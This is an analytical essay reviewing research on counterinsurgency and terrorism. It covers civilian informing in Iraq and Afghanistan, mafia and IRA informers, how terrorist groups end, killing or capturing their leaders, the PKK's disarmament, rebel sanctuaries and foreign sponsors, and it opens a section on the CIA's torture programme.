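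These results fit the model, but the study did not count tips. Aid could also have reduced attacks by winning over local leaders or by giving young men jobs. The evidence for the jobs explanation is weak, since districts with higher unemployment had fewer attacks. Other changes in 2007 are harder to rule out. The result holds without Baghdad, where many of the extra American troops went, but deals with Sunni insurgents were spreading outside the capital too. Aid may also have worked less well elsewhere. *Hearts and minds cannot be bought* judges reconstruction in Afghanistan to have been ineffective.

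### Who gets the blame for civilian deaths?

Civilians might also punish whichever side hurts them, by giving the government more information when insurgents harm them and less when its own side does. Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), looked for signs of this in weekly records of attacks and civilian deaths across Iraq's 104 districts. Whether a stray bullet kills someone depends partly on luck, such as who is standing near a window, so they treated a week with unusually many deaths as something like a natural experiment.

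Insurgent attacks rose in the week after the American-led Coalition killed civilians and fell in the week after insurgents killed civilians. The direction of these effects is much more certain than their size. In the main analysis, each civilian the Coalition killed led to 0.003 extra attacks per 100,000 people. When Condra and Shapiro instead compared weeks with similar recent histories of violence, the figure was 0.16. In that comparison, the fall after insurgent killings was no longer statistically significant. On the larger estimate, an incident in which the Coalition killed two civilians led to about one more attack in an average district the following week.

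Both reactions appeared in gun attacks and roadside bombings. Neighbours have the best chance of seeing insurgents prepare these kinds of attack, which suggests that information was at least part of the reason.

In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, Shaver and Shapiro (2021) counted tips directly, using declassified records from 13 Iraqi provinces between June 2007 and July 2008. Each civilian killed by insurgents led to about 0.2 more useful tips the next week, while each one killed by the Coalition led to about 0.64 fewer, though this decrease was statistically significant only in weighted versions of the analysis.

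In an earlier draft, Shaver and Shapiro (2016) explain why people might react more strongly to the Coalition. Iraqis who were angry with the Americans could safely say nothing, as most people did anyway, but those who were angry with the insurgents had to call a hotline. If insurgents at a checkpoint found the number in a caller's phone, they would almost certainly torture and kill him. The main hotline, which police from Northern Ireland helped set up, received more than 5,000 calls a day, and three in four were harassment or death threats.

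These effects are small. The Coalition killed an average of 1.7 civilians per province per week, so even on the larger estimate, killing none would have brought in only about one more tip a week, compared with a median of 24. But this method measures only the reaction within a week, so it would miss a slower loss of trust after years of careless shooting.

Tips from civilians help armies. *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations* (Wright, Condra and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in Afghanistan every 12 tips about bombs led soldiers to find and clear one more roadside bomb. Afghans also gave more tips after insurgent attacks that harmed civilians. The published averages imply only about one extra tip for every six such attacks, although Wright and colleagues call this a fourfold increase. They could not obtain records of civilians harmed by foreign or government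 troops, so the study does not show what a government gains by restraint.

Governments may be able to increase that loss by publicising the violence. *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties* (Condra and Shapiro, 2014) reports that simply telling people their country suffers more violence than its neighbours can reduce support for violent groups.

### Mafia witnesses

Tommaso Buscetta, a Sicilian mafioso, began talking to Italian magistrates in 1984, after a rival faction killed two of his sons and several other relatives. His evidence helped convict more than 300 people in a single trial. Few other mafiosi did the same at first, because the Mafia killed those who talked and often their families.

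A 1991 Italian law offered mafia members who testified lighter punishment, protection and money. *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2014) compared data from before and after the law and found that it appeared to deter crime and help prosecutors. How well it worked depended on how efficient the courts were. The comparison cannot completely isolate the law's effect, because the Mafia murdered the judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino in 1992, and the state responded by sending soldiers to Sicily and isolating mafia bosses in prison.

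*Accomplice-Witnesses, Organized Crime and Corruption* (2009), an earlier version of the study, argues that how large an amnesty should be depends on how well the state protects its witnesses, how reliable they are, how loyal the criminals are to each other and how much outside help the criminals have. The case of Santino Di Matteo shows that protection has to extend to witnesses' families. After he confessed to taking part in Falcone's murder, the Mafia kidnapped his 12-year-old son in 1993 to make him retract his confession. It held the boy for more than two years and then strangled him.

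The United States had combined threats and protection earlier, in the Organized Crime Control Act of 1970. One part of the Act, known as RICO, made it a crime to run an organisation through a "pattern of racketeering", which requires at least two crimes from a long list within ten years. Prosecutors could charge a boss for running the organisation, even if he had never killed anyone himself. Long RICO sentences gave his subordinates a reason to testify, and another part of the Act allowed the government to protect and relocate them. The US Marshals Service, which runs the witness protection programme, says that no witness who followed its rules has been killed.

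These bargains are lawful, but they let some very violent people off lightly. Salvatore Gravano, whose testimony helped convict the New York boss John Gotti in 1992, admitted involvement in 19 murders and received a five-year sentence. He later went back to prison for running a drug ring.

### Informers inside the IRA

The Provisional IRA also killed suspected informers, but people still informed on it. According to research quoted by Wright and colleagues, their motives included spite, desperation and self-preservation, and some came to believe that what their organisation was doing was wrong.

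In the early 1980s the authorities in Northern Ireland put some of these people in the witness box. In August 1983 a judge sitting without a jury jailed 22 people on the evidence of one IRA member, Christopher Black. Black had been promised immunity, so he had a strong motive to say what the police wanted to hear. The Court of Appeal overturned 18 of the convictions three years later, and prosecutors soon gave up such trials. The state lost convictions because of the rules of proof, though some of those whose convictions were overturned may have been innocent.

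An informer who stayed inside the IRA had to keep its trust, which could mean taking part in its crimes. The most notorious case is the British Army agent known as Stakeknife, whom journalists identified in 2003 as Freddie Scappaticci, though he denied it. Stakeknife belonged to the IRA unit that interrogated and killed suspected informers. Operation Kenova, a police inquiry, reported in 2024 that the security forces had sometimes known about planned murders and failed to prevent them, partly to protect their agents. The inquiry put the number of lives Stakeknife saved between high single figures and low double figures, not the hundreds that some people had claimed. It concluded that the operation had probably led to more deaths than it prevented.

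The same thing can happen to police who face no insurgency. In Boston, FBI agents protected the gangster James "Whitey" Bulger for years as an informer against the Italian Mafia, while he went on killing people. Rules of permission could help by requiring handlers to justify an agent's crimes to someone outside the operation. Britain had no clear law on crimes by agents until 2021, when Parliament created a system for authorising them in advance.

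What the IRA informers achieved is also uncertain. The historian Thomas Leahy argues in *The Intelligence War against the IRA* (2020) that the informers did not force the IRA to give up its campaign, partly because its small rural units were hard to infiltrate. If he is right, the state tolerated murders to gain an advantage that didn't decide the conflict.

### Emergency calls in Milwaukee

Calling the police is much safer in most American neighbourhoods than it was in wartime Baghdad, so people's opinion of the police should have more influence on whether they call. In October 2004, off-duty police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, an unarmed black man, and a local newspaper published the story the following February. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) estimates that the story led residents to make about 22,200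 fewer emergency calls, that the drop was concentrated in black neighbourhoods, and that it lasted more than a year.

Michael Zoorob reanalysed the data in 2020 and found that the result depended on one abnormal week, the last in the data, 47 weeks after the story. Without that week, the fall in calls was not statistically significant. He also found no fall when he used methods that focused on the weeks around publication, and the raw number of calls looked steady. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk defended their conclusion in a published reply.

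Zoorob's objection is serious, because a change this large should not disappear when a researcher removes one week of data. Trust may have declined slowly, in which case methods that cover only the weeks around the story would miss it. But a slow decline is also hard to separate from everything else that changed in Milwaukee that year. The original article reported that calls fell after other cases of police violence too, which gives its conclusion some support, but the Jude case alone is no longer strong evidence.

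A later study by Desmond Ang and colleagues used a better measure, the number of emergency calls per gunshot detected by street microphones in eight American cities. This helps to separate a fall in reporting from a fall in crime. Calls per gunshot dropped sharply after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. But protests and the pandemic disrupted the same months, and some people may have stopped calling because they did not expect anyone to come.

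### Control, fear or legitimacy?

On a rival view, how people feel about the state has little effect on whether they inform. In his theory of civil war, Kalyvas predicts that people will denounce rebels where the government is firmly in control, because rebels there cannot easily take revenge. He predicts that nobody will inform where control is evenly divided. If he is right, a government that wants information should send more soldiers, and behaving better will gain it little.

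Much of the evidence supports his view about fear. The tribes of Anbar turned on al-Qaida for good only when American troops could protect them. In a survey, people in Baghdad who had seen a crime and not reported it most often said they feared revenge. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) found that insurgent violence in Iraq fell as mobile phone coverage spread, probably because phones made informing safer. The Taliban seem to have seen phones as a threat too, since they ordered phone companies to switch off their towers at night.

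But control cannot explain everything, because it seldom changes much within a week, yet the number of tips in Iraq changed within a week of civilian deaths. Ethnicity may also matter. In *Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing* (2015), Lyall, Shiraito and Imai surveyed 2,700 Pashtuns and Tajiks in 100 Afghan villages about a programme that asked civilians for tips. They randomly varied whether respondents heard that a Pashtun, a Tajik or a foreign spokesman endorsed it. Respondents viewed the programme more favourably when the endorsement came from their own ethnic group. This effect was stronger among Tajiks, and it persisted after the researchers allowed for which side controlled the area. However, answering a survey is much less dangerous than informing, so the bias might matter less when people decide whether to inform.

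People may cooperate out of revenge or ethnic loyalty without seeing the government as legitimate. A man who reports the insurgents who killed his brother may still think the government has no right to rule him. The psychologist Tom Tyler's surveys in American cities do link legitimacy to cooperation, since people who think the police treat them fairly are more likely to say they would help the police. But people who already like the police may be more inclined both to call them fair and to say they would help.

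Experiments avoid this problem, but their results conflict. When police in Queensland, Australia, used a script designed to show respect and explain their reasons at randomly chosen roadside breath tests, drivers thought better of them. In a similar trial in Scotland, drivers' trust in the police fell slightly. Neither trial measured whether drivers later reported more crimes.

Fair treatment probably brings in more information where informers are reasonably safe than where they risk being killed, but researchers have not yet shown how much more.

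## How do terrorist and insurgent groups come to an end?

Most groups that use violence for political ends never grow large enough to fight a war like those in Malaya or Algeria. *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki 2008) lists 648 terrorist groups active at some point between 1968 and 2006, nearly two-thirds of which had fewer than 100 members. In 2006, 244 of the groups were still active. Another 136 had splintered, meaning their members had gone on to join or found other violent groups. The remaining 268 had ended, with most of their members giving up terrorism.

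For each of these, Jones and Libicki chose the one cause they thought mattered most. "Policing" means that police or intelligence services arrested or killed key members, and "military force" means that soldiers did. "Politics" means that the group turned to non-violent methods, with or without a peace deal, and "victory" means that it got what it wanted. They also separated groups fighting an insurgency from the rest, using almost the same minimum number of deaths as Lyall and Wilson.

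| Main cause of the ending | All groups | Groups fighting an insurgency | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 114 (43%) | 18 (47%) | 96 (42%) |
| Policing | 107 (40%) | 2 (5%) | 105 (46%) |
| Victory | 27 (10%) | 10 (26%) | 17 (7%) |
| Military force | 20 (7%) | 8 (21%) | 12 (5%) |
| Total | 268 | 38 | 230 |

Policing almost never defeated groups with more than 1,000 members, which can usually outgun the police. Groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time. Insurgent groups were harder to get rid of by any method, and half of the 84 were still active in 2006.

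The 43 per cent of groups counted as ending through politics include tiny protest groups that signed no peace agreement, such as Gracchus Babeuf, which carried out several attacks in France in 1990 and 1991, mainly over the first Gulf War, and then stopped. The groups counted as victorious include several Armenian ones that disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent, though they had done nothing to bring this about.

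"Policing" does not necessarily mean lawful policing, since cases are classified by who acted, not by whether they followed the rules. Jones and Libicki cite the defeat of the Quebec Liberation Front in the early 1970s as a success for surveillance, informers and arrests. But in October 1970, after the group kidnapped a British diplomat and a Quebec minister, the Canadian government suspended normal legal protections and the police arrested nearly 500 people without charge.

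### Are police better than soldiers?

Jones and Libicki concluded that the United States should rely mainly on policing and intelligence against al-Qaida. Their counts are weak support for this, because governments send police after a group of a dozen and an army after a force of 10,000. The counts also leave out campaigns that failed. If police had pursued 400 groups and armies 40 (invented figures), the police would have succeeded 27 per cent of the time and the armies 50 per cent.

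Selection effects are the main weakness of nearly all research on how groups end, because governments do not choose their methods at random. The counts do support the narrower conclusion that police seldom defeat a full-scale insurgency on their own, and they show that many small groups ended without anyone sending in an army.

Later datasets give similar totals, partly because they reuse the same information. In *Determinants of the Demise of Terrorist Organizations*, Gaibulloev and Sandler (2013) found that just over 63 per cent of 586 groups ended between 1970 and 2007, compared with 62 per cent in Jones and Libicki's RAND study. They took their data on groups from that study, so their result does not independently confirm it.

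They did find that groups lasted longer in democracies, whereas Jones and Libicki had found no link between the type of government and a group's lifespan. The rules that democracies follow could help groups survive longer. Press freedom could also explain the finding, because a fading group looks active for longer where newspapers report its last few attacks.

A second study, Gaibulloev and Sandler's *An empirical analysis of alternative ways that terrorist groups end* (2014), sorted endings into splintering, defeat by force, and politics or victory, and found that different factors affected each. Each category would account for about a third of the 404 endings in Jones and Libicki's data. Combining politics with victory avoids some difficult judgements, since a group that wins half its demands and some seats in parliament could belong under either. However, combining police with soldiers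 under defeat by force makes the data less useful for judging what a rule-bound defender can achieve.

### Six ways to end

Audrey Kurth Cronin's *How Terrorism Ends* (2009) describes six routes, based more on history than on statistics.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| The state captures or kills the leader | Peruvian police caught Abimael Guzmán, the founder of the Maoist group Shining Path, in 1992, and its violence soon declined |
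| Negotiation | The Provisional IRA gave up its campaign after the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 |
| Success | The African National Congress suspended its armed struggle in 1990 and won South Africa's first fully democratic election in 1994 |
| Failure, through infighting or loss of support | Italy's Red Brigades lost sympathisers after murdering the former prime minister Aldo Moro in 1978 |
| Repression | Russia hanged or imprisoned the leaders of the People's Will after the group killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881 |
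| Reorientation, into crime or another kind of violence | Abu Sayyaf, an Islamist separatist group in the Philippines, turned increasingly to kidnapping for ransom |

One group's decline can fit several routes. Shining Path lost its leader, Guzmán, but Cronin had earlier listed it among the groups that military force had weakened or ended. According to NDU Press (2023), the political scientist Jenna Jordan blames its decline mainly on poor organisation and the loss of local support. Whatever Guzmán's arrest contributed, it was the result of detective work. The army had massacred villagers for years without defeating the group, and a small police unit then found him partly by searching the rubbish from a house in Lima.

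### Does removing the leader work?

Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) concluded that killing or capturing leaders is usually ineffective and may even help a group survive. She judged effectiveness by whether the group collapsed within two years. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that 70 per cent of the groups that kept their leaders eventually collapsed, a higher share than among those that lost them. Older, larger and religious groups were the most likely to survive. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, part of her explanation is that older and larger groups have developed offices and hierarchies, which presumably makes a leader easier to replace.

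The 70 per cent figure may have a simpler explanation. A group that falls apart after six months gives the police little time to catch its leader, so it will probably be counted as one that collapsed without losing its leader. A group that lasts thirty years will probably lose a leader at some point. Long survival would then cause the loss of leaders, not the reverse.

In *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), Price measured how many years 207 terrorist groups lasted. His data included 204 cases in which a state killed or captured a top leader. To exclude trivial groups, he generally required at least four attacks, one of them fatal. He counted a group as finished once it had gone two years without an attack. He argues that terrorist leaders are harder to replace than drug bosses, whose followers work for money.

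Price found that groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as those that had not. If, as a made-up example, a group normally had a 3 per cent chance of ending in a given year, losing its leader would raise this to about 11 to 20 per cent, so most groups would still survive the year. Jordan (2012), reviewing Price's work in *Article Review 15*, reports that 30 per cent of groups ended within two years of losing a leader. She asks how long the other 70 per cent took to end, because a collapse ten years later may have had other causes.

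Price's result could also be too favourable. The police may catch a leader because the group is already falling apart and its members have begun to inform. In that case the group might have ended soon anyway.

*Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston, 2012) deals with this problem by comparing successful attempts on insurgent leaders with failed ones. Luck often decides which attempts succeed. In September 2003, for example, Israel bombed a house in Gaza where the leaders of the Palestinian group Hamas were meeting, but they were on the ground floor and survived. In Johnston's data, which cover 1975 to 2003, successful attempts made wars more likely to end soon and governments more likely to win, and insurgent attacks fell more often after successes than after failures. The successful and failed cases were similar in type of government, wealth, altitude and distance from the capital, but not in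 population.

This is the best of the three designs for measuring what a successful strike does, but it doesn't show whether a government should attempt one. Suppose killing a leader changes nothing, while a failed attempt kills his family and brings in recruits. Successful attempts would then look better than failures, yet the government would have done best to leave him alone. Jordan makes a similar objection, and adds that a group whose leader escapes once may lose him later. Israel killed Hamas's founder, Ahmed Yassin, six months after he survived the Gaza bombing, and Hamas won the Palestinian parliamentary election less than two years later.

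Killing leaders can also provoke revenge. After Israel killed the Hamas bomb-maker Yahya Ayyash in 1996, four bus bombings killed more than fifty people. But according to a Belfer Center summary of Johnston's research, there is little evidence that removing insurgent leaders causes this kind of violence.

The three researchers disagree on several details that matter for policy.

| | Jordan | Price | Johnston |
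|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome measured | Collapse within two years | Years until the group ends | Result and length of the war, and number of attacks |
| Older groups | Hard to destroy, especially after 20 years | Little or no effect after 20 years | Effect may be larger after 10 years |
| Religious groups | More likely to survive | More likely to end | Works whatever the group's aims |
| Killing or capture | Killing the top leader works better | No clear difference | Killing probably works better |

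The studies disagree partly because they used different samples. Johnston studied insurgencies, including some whose fighters did not target civilians, while Price studied terrorist groups. Johnston also grouped all campaigns older than ten years together, which could hide a decline in the effect after twenty years. The disagreement about religious groups is harder to explain, because Price and Jordan both studied terrorist groups. Price thinks religious groups depend heavily on a leader to interpret their beliefs.

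The difference between killing and capture matters most to a state that has to arrest people when it can. If Price is right, that rule puts it at little disadvantage. A captured leader can also give information or order his followers to stop fighting, though they may take hostages to demand his release.

### The Provisional IRA

The Provisional IRA took more than ten years to come to an end. It declared a ceasefire in 1994, broke it with a bomb in London in 1996 and restored it in 1997. The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 kept Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom for as long as most people there wanted to stay, and created a government in which both communities would share power. It also promised early release for prisoners whose organisations kept to a ceasefire.

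Jones and Libicki use the agreement to illustrate their finding that groups with limited aims are more likely to end through politics. A group that wants to change a policy or a border leaves something to bargain over, unlike one that wants to remake society. A united Ireland was a large demand, but Britain could offer a way to pursue it by voting. British policing had also made the IRA's armed campaign harder to sustain, and its political allies in Sinn Féin were winning elections. Policing may therefore contribute a good deal to an ending that researchers code as "politics".

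The Good Friday Agreement aimed for full disarmament within two years. Britain had released most of the eligible prisoners by the summer of 2000, but the IRA did not formally end its campaign until July 2005. That September, an international commission confirmed that the IRA had destroyed its weapons. In the meantime, disputes over the weapons repeatedly brought down the power-sharing government. Some IRA members rejected the peace process and formed the Real IRA, whose bomb in Omagh killed 29 people four months after the agreement.

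### The PKK

The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) began fighting the Turkish state in 1984, at first for an independent Kurdish state and later for autonomy. The conflict has killed more than 40,000 people, according to Xinhua's *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026).

In 1999 Turkish agents captured the PKK's founder, Abdullah Öcalan, in Kenya. The group declared a ceasefire and withdrew many of its fighters to northern Iraq, and some scholars credited the arrest with destroying it. But the PKK returned to war in 2004, so anyone who had called the arrest a lasting success in 2003 would have been wrong. Because Turkey had imprisoned Öcalan rather than killed him, he was able to call on the group to dissolve in February 2025, and in May it announced that it would.

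In August 2026 the Turkish parliament passed a law on the return of PKK fighters by 468 votes to 88. It allows lower-ranking members to come home from Iraq if they were not involved in killings or other serious crimes, but it excludes Öcalan and other senior leaders. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026), these provisions will not apply until the security agencies find that the PKK has ceased to exist and surrendered all its weapons, and the National Security Council confirms and publishes that finding.

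Britain released prisoners before the IRA disarmed, whereas Turkey wants the PKK to disarm first. Whichever side acts first risks being cheated by the other. Research on civil wars cited by Jones and Libicki suggests that peace talks almost always fail unless an outside party enforces the result. In Northern Ireland, an international commission verified disarmament, but in Turkey the state's own agencies will judge whether the PKK has disarmed. Cemil Bayık, a PKK leader, complained in The Jerusalem Post's *PKK warns Turkey disarmament process could stall without political reforms* that the law does not clearly link giving up weapons to a place in democratic politics.

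On 8 October 2026 the PKK said that its last fighters had left Turkey and that it had abandoned four tunnels and positions in northern Iraq. The Levant Files' *PKK Says Its Last Fighters Have Left Turkey* (2026) notes that there was no independently verified count of fighters or weapons. In late November, Inkstick's *After the PKK Disarms, What Future Awaits Its Fighters?* (2026) said the group had laid down its arms. But by early December there was still no sign that the National Security Council had confirmed the disarmament, so PKK members could not yet use the law to go home.

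## How much do sanctuaries and foreign sponsors matter?

The PKK survived for four decades partly because its fighters could retreat into the mountains of northern Iraq, where Turkish police could not arrest them. A *sanctuary* is territory, usually across a border, where a group can live, train and recover out of its enemy's reach. According to The North Texan, the political scientist Idean Salehyan studied civil wars since 1945 and found that a majority of rebel organisations had operated from neighbouring countries.

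### What rebels gain abroad

In a sanctuary, fighters can rest, train and store weapons, and leaders can plan without expecting a raid. Nearby refugee camps often supply recruits and food, especially when the camps are poorly guarded. A *sponsor*, usually a foreign government, provides money, weapons, training or diplomatic backing. Many sponsors also offer sanctuary, but a weak government may have foreign rebels on its territory because it can't remove them.

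Every part of a counterinsurgency is harder when the rebels are based across a border, as Salehyan (2010) explains in *Transnational Insurgencies and the Escalation of Regional Conflict*. The army cannot freely attack them there, it has few informers, and it can't win over the local people by governing them well. Peace talks are harder too, because the government can't be sure that fighters abroad will disarm.

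Salehyan's *Transnational Rebels* (2007), which uses data on civil conflicts from 1951 to 1999, found that wars lasted longer when rebels had bases abroad. This may be partly because strong groups are better at both setting up bases and surviving.

Sponsors lengthen wars by replacing what their clients lose. North Vietnam may have lost 100,000 troops in its 1972 Easter Offensive, and China sent equipment to replace the destroyed weapons, according to Connable and Libicki's *How Insurgencies End* (2010).

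### How often supported insurgents win

Connable and Libicki studied 89 insurgencies for RAND. The table leaves out 35 that were still going on or had a mixed result, such as a negotiated settlement. Each of the other 54 appears twice, once under sanctuary and once under support.

| | Insurgents won | Government won | Insurgents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanctuary** | | | |
| None | 3 | 13 | 19% |
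| In a country that could not keep them out | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| In a country that let them stay | 20 | 12 | 63% |
| **Outside support** | | | |
| None | 1 | 12 | 8% |
| Only from non-state groups, such as emigrants | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| From a state, but it ended | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| From a state, and it lasted | 19 | 3 | 86% |

Insurgents with a willing host won more than three times as often as those with no sanctuary. Groups without any outside support hardly ever won. (The book's text gives them 3 victories in 18 wars instead of 1 in 13, but that is still a poor record.)

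The figures don't establish the claim in RAND's summary that sanctuary improves the insurgents' chances "only if it is provided voluntarily." Only six wars with an unwilling host had a clear winner, and insurgents won half of them, a higher share than among groups with no sanctuary. Five of the 14 groups with unwilling hosts also had no outside support, so the lack of a sponsor may explain any weakness.

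The largest gap in outcomes is between groups that kept a state's support and groups that lost it. But sponsors sometimes abandon groups because the groups are losing, and a group that wins quickly gives its sponsor little time to withdraw. Either effect would produce a gap even if the support made no difference, so the gap doesn't show that cutting off sponsors would turn most insurgent victories into defeats. Connable and Libicki warn that their findings are correlations.

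Governments, by contrast, won less often when they had foreign help. Those with foreign troops or air support won 4 of 9 decided wars, those with only money or advisers won 2 of 6, and those with no significant help won 22 of 39. This is probably at least partly a selection effect, since a government that is winning seldom needs to invite a foreign army.

### What sponsors cost the group

Sponsors usually back rebels to weaken a rival without fighting it directly, and they may not care whether the rebels win. Some support one faction against another to keep control of the movement, and many withdraw their support when their interests change.

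UNITA, an Angolan group, fought the Portuguese and then the government that replaced them. At least a dozen governments helped it between the 1960s and 2002, but few did so consistently. China trained its leader, Jonas Savimbi, and 11 of his men, sent a few weapons and later switched its support to other groups. UNITA hurt itself politically when it cut a railway that carried trade to Zambia, one of its main sponsors. Connable and Libicki blame much of UNITA's failure on inconsistent support. However, its rival, the MPLA, had Soviet tanks and thousands of Cuban troops, which would have been hard to beat with any sponsor.

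A sponsor can make a group's destruction more likely. Carter (2012), in *A blessing or a curse?*, used new data on terrorist groups to separate the effects of a sponsor's resources from those of a safe haven. The resources helped groups maintain themselves. But when a sponsor also provided a safe haven, the state under attack was more likely to eliminate the group by force. Carter argues that a host wants to avoid military operations on its own territory, so it has a reason to pass information about the group to that state. A simpler possible explanation is that a group with a known base is easier to find and attack.

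Carter's result may differ from the RAND figures because he studied terrorist groups, most of which are much smaller than insurgent armies, and measured whether they were destroyed, not whether they lost a war. Both results could also be true of the same groups. If a haven keeps a group from falling apart on its own, the group has more time either to win or to be caught.

### The Greek civil war

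Communist guerrillas in Greece lost their main sanctuary near the end of their war. After the Second World War, Yugoslavia gave them weapons, training and bases, and Albania gave them less. During 1948 the Greek army drove them out of some of their mountain strongholds, but they crossed the border, regrouped and came back. The army was still struggling at the end of the year, despite nearly doubling in size and receiving substantial American aid.

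The Greek army improved early in 1949 under a new commander. It had nearly 200,000 men against about 20,000 guerrillas, who had made its job easier by trying to hold ground like regular soldiers. In July, Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, closed the border because the Greek communists had sided with the Soviet Union in its quarrel with him. The guerrillas lost most of their supplies, and the war ended within months.

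Connable and Libicki judge that the loss of Yugoslavia was essential to the guerrillas' defeat. But the guerrillas were already on the defensive by early summer, and the government had removed many of the mountain villagers who fed them. The border closure probably affected how quickly the war ended more than who won it. The fighting in 1948 suggests that the army could not have finished the war so soon with the border open.

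Greece did little to bring about the border closure. The United Nations had sent observers to the border in 1947, but Yugoslavia and Albania refused to cooperate with them. Malaya's insurgents never had a friendly country supplying them.

### What the law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force on each other's territory, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. A government may also invite foreign troops in. An army chasing rebels may therefore know exactly where they are across the border and still need the neighbour's consent to pursue them. The rule also protects the neighbour's own citizens from a foreign army, and it shields states that shelter criminal hackers.

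Governments disagree about how far self-defence extends. The United States, Israel and Turkey have claimed a right to attack armed groups in countries that are "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Critics reply that this lets powerful states decide when a weaker country loses its legal protection from attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States, that arming foreign rebels is illegal but is not in itself an armed attack. Under that ruling, a government cannot lawfully invade a neighbour in self-defence if the neighbour has only supplied weapons to rebels.

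Many governments use or threaten force anyway. Salehyan listed rebel groups active since 1990 that made extensive use of a neighbour's territory, and found 41 pairs of a state under attack and a host state. In 24 pairs, the two governments came into conflict, ranging from threats to full-scale war. Six pairs cooperated, and 11 did neither. Many of the hosts were already enemies of the state under attack and backed the rebels for that reason, so the rebels were not the only cause of these conflicts.

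Raids on foreign sanctuaries can work without starting a war. Colombia bombed a rebel camp in Ecuador in March 2008 and killed a senior commander, Raúl Reyes. Ecuador and Venezuela moved troops towards their borders with Colombia but did not attack. Rwanda's invasions of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had much worse consequences. Hutu fighters had used the country as a base after the 1994 genocide. Rwanda's first invasion helped to overthrow the Zairean government. Its second, meant to remove the new government, failed. Armies from across Africa joined the war, and millions of people died.

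Whether pressure works depends partly on the host. Arsenault and Bacon's *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens* sorts sanctuaries by whether the host government wants to act against a group and whether it is able to. Syria was able but unwilling to act against the PKK until October 1998, when Turkey threatened it with war. Syria then expelled Abdullah Öcalan, which led to his capture four months later. Bhutan had spent years trying to persuade Indian rebels to leave its territory. In December 2003 its army attacked them, with considerable Indian help, in its first military action for 140 years.

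Treaties are another option when two states shelter each other's rebels, because both have something to offer. Sudan and Eritrea agreed to stop in 1999, after years of raids and shelling. Iran and Turkey both faced Kurdish rebels and began cooperating on border security in 1992, though Turkey complained for years that Iran was doing too little.

A government can also close its own side of the border without anyone else's consent. In *Defeating Transnational Insurgencies* (2005), Paul Staniland argues that fences and border defences should be central to fighting rebels who have bases abroad. France's barrier along the Tunisian border supports his military argument, though it didn't save French rule in Algeria. Closing a border may also change how the remaining rebels fight. Rebels who can no longer get supplies from abroad depend more on local people, so they may treat them better and switch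 from large attacks to ambushes and bombs.

### The Taliban and Pakistan

When American and allied Afghan forces drove the Taliban from power in 2001, the survivors crossed into Pakistan. Their leaders settled around the city of Quetta, and many fighters went to the tribal areas along the border, where they had relatives and fellow tribesmen. By 2006 the Taliban were strong enough to seize several districts in southern Afghanistan. Connable and Libicki cite reports from 2009 that parts of the Pakistani state were still giving them money and supplies, even as the Pakistani army fought militants near the border.

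The United States had the military power to attack this sanctuary but depended on its host, Pakistan, for the road route that carried much of the equipment for the war. After American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border post in November 2011, Pakistan closed the route for seven months. American drones killed many militants in the tribal areas, and in 2016 one killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, elsewhere in Pakistan. The Taliban named a successor within days.

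Relying on Pakistan for sanctuary also exposed the Taliban to Pakistani pressure. In 2010 Pakistani agents arrested their deputy leader, Abdul Ghani Baradar, reportedly because he had been in contact with the Afghan government without Pakistan's approval. Pakistan released him in 2018 at the request of the United States, and he later signed the 2020 agreement under which American troops left.

The sanctuary mattered more to the Taliban's recovery after 2001 than to their capture of Kabul in 2021. By then they held much of the Afghan countryside and depended less on bases abroad. The Afghan army had also lost most of its American air support and the foreign contractors who maintained its aircraft, and many units surrendered with little fighting.

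Pakistan then faced more attacks on its own soldiers and police by the Pakistani Taliban, a separate group allied to the Afghan one. Pakistan says that the group operates from Afghanistan, and United Nations monitors have reported that the Afghan Taliban support it, but the Afghan Taliban deny this.

Pakistan has tried most of the available remedies for the Pakistani Taliban's sanctuary in Afghanistan. By early 2022 its army said it had fenced 94 per cent of the roughly 2,600-kilometre border, yet attacks continued to rise. Pakistan bombed targets in Afghanistan in 2022 and again in 2024. In October 2025 fighting along the border killed dozens of people before Qatar and Turkey arranged a ceasefire, and talks the following month broke down over the militants. The Afghan Taliban have reasons to resist the pressure. The Pakistani Taliban fought beside them against the Americans, and trying to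 expel the group's fighters might drive some to join the Islamic State.

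## Do torture, bulk surveillance and legal shortcuts help?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States set aside rules on harm, surveillance and legal process. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tortured prisoners. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, without a court order for each person. The military held suspects for years without trial and planned to convict some of them on evidence that an ordinary court would reject. Other governments have taken similar steps, and their gains have varied widely.

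### What the CIA programme produced

The CIA held at least 119 prisoners in secret prisons and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on at least 39 of them. The techniques included waterboarding (a form of near-drowning) and keeping prisoners awake for up to a week. According to *Statement from Director Brennan on the SSCI Study* (Brennan, 2014), the CIA last used the techniques in December 2007, and President Barack Obama banned them in January 2009.

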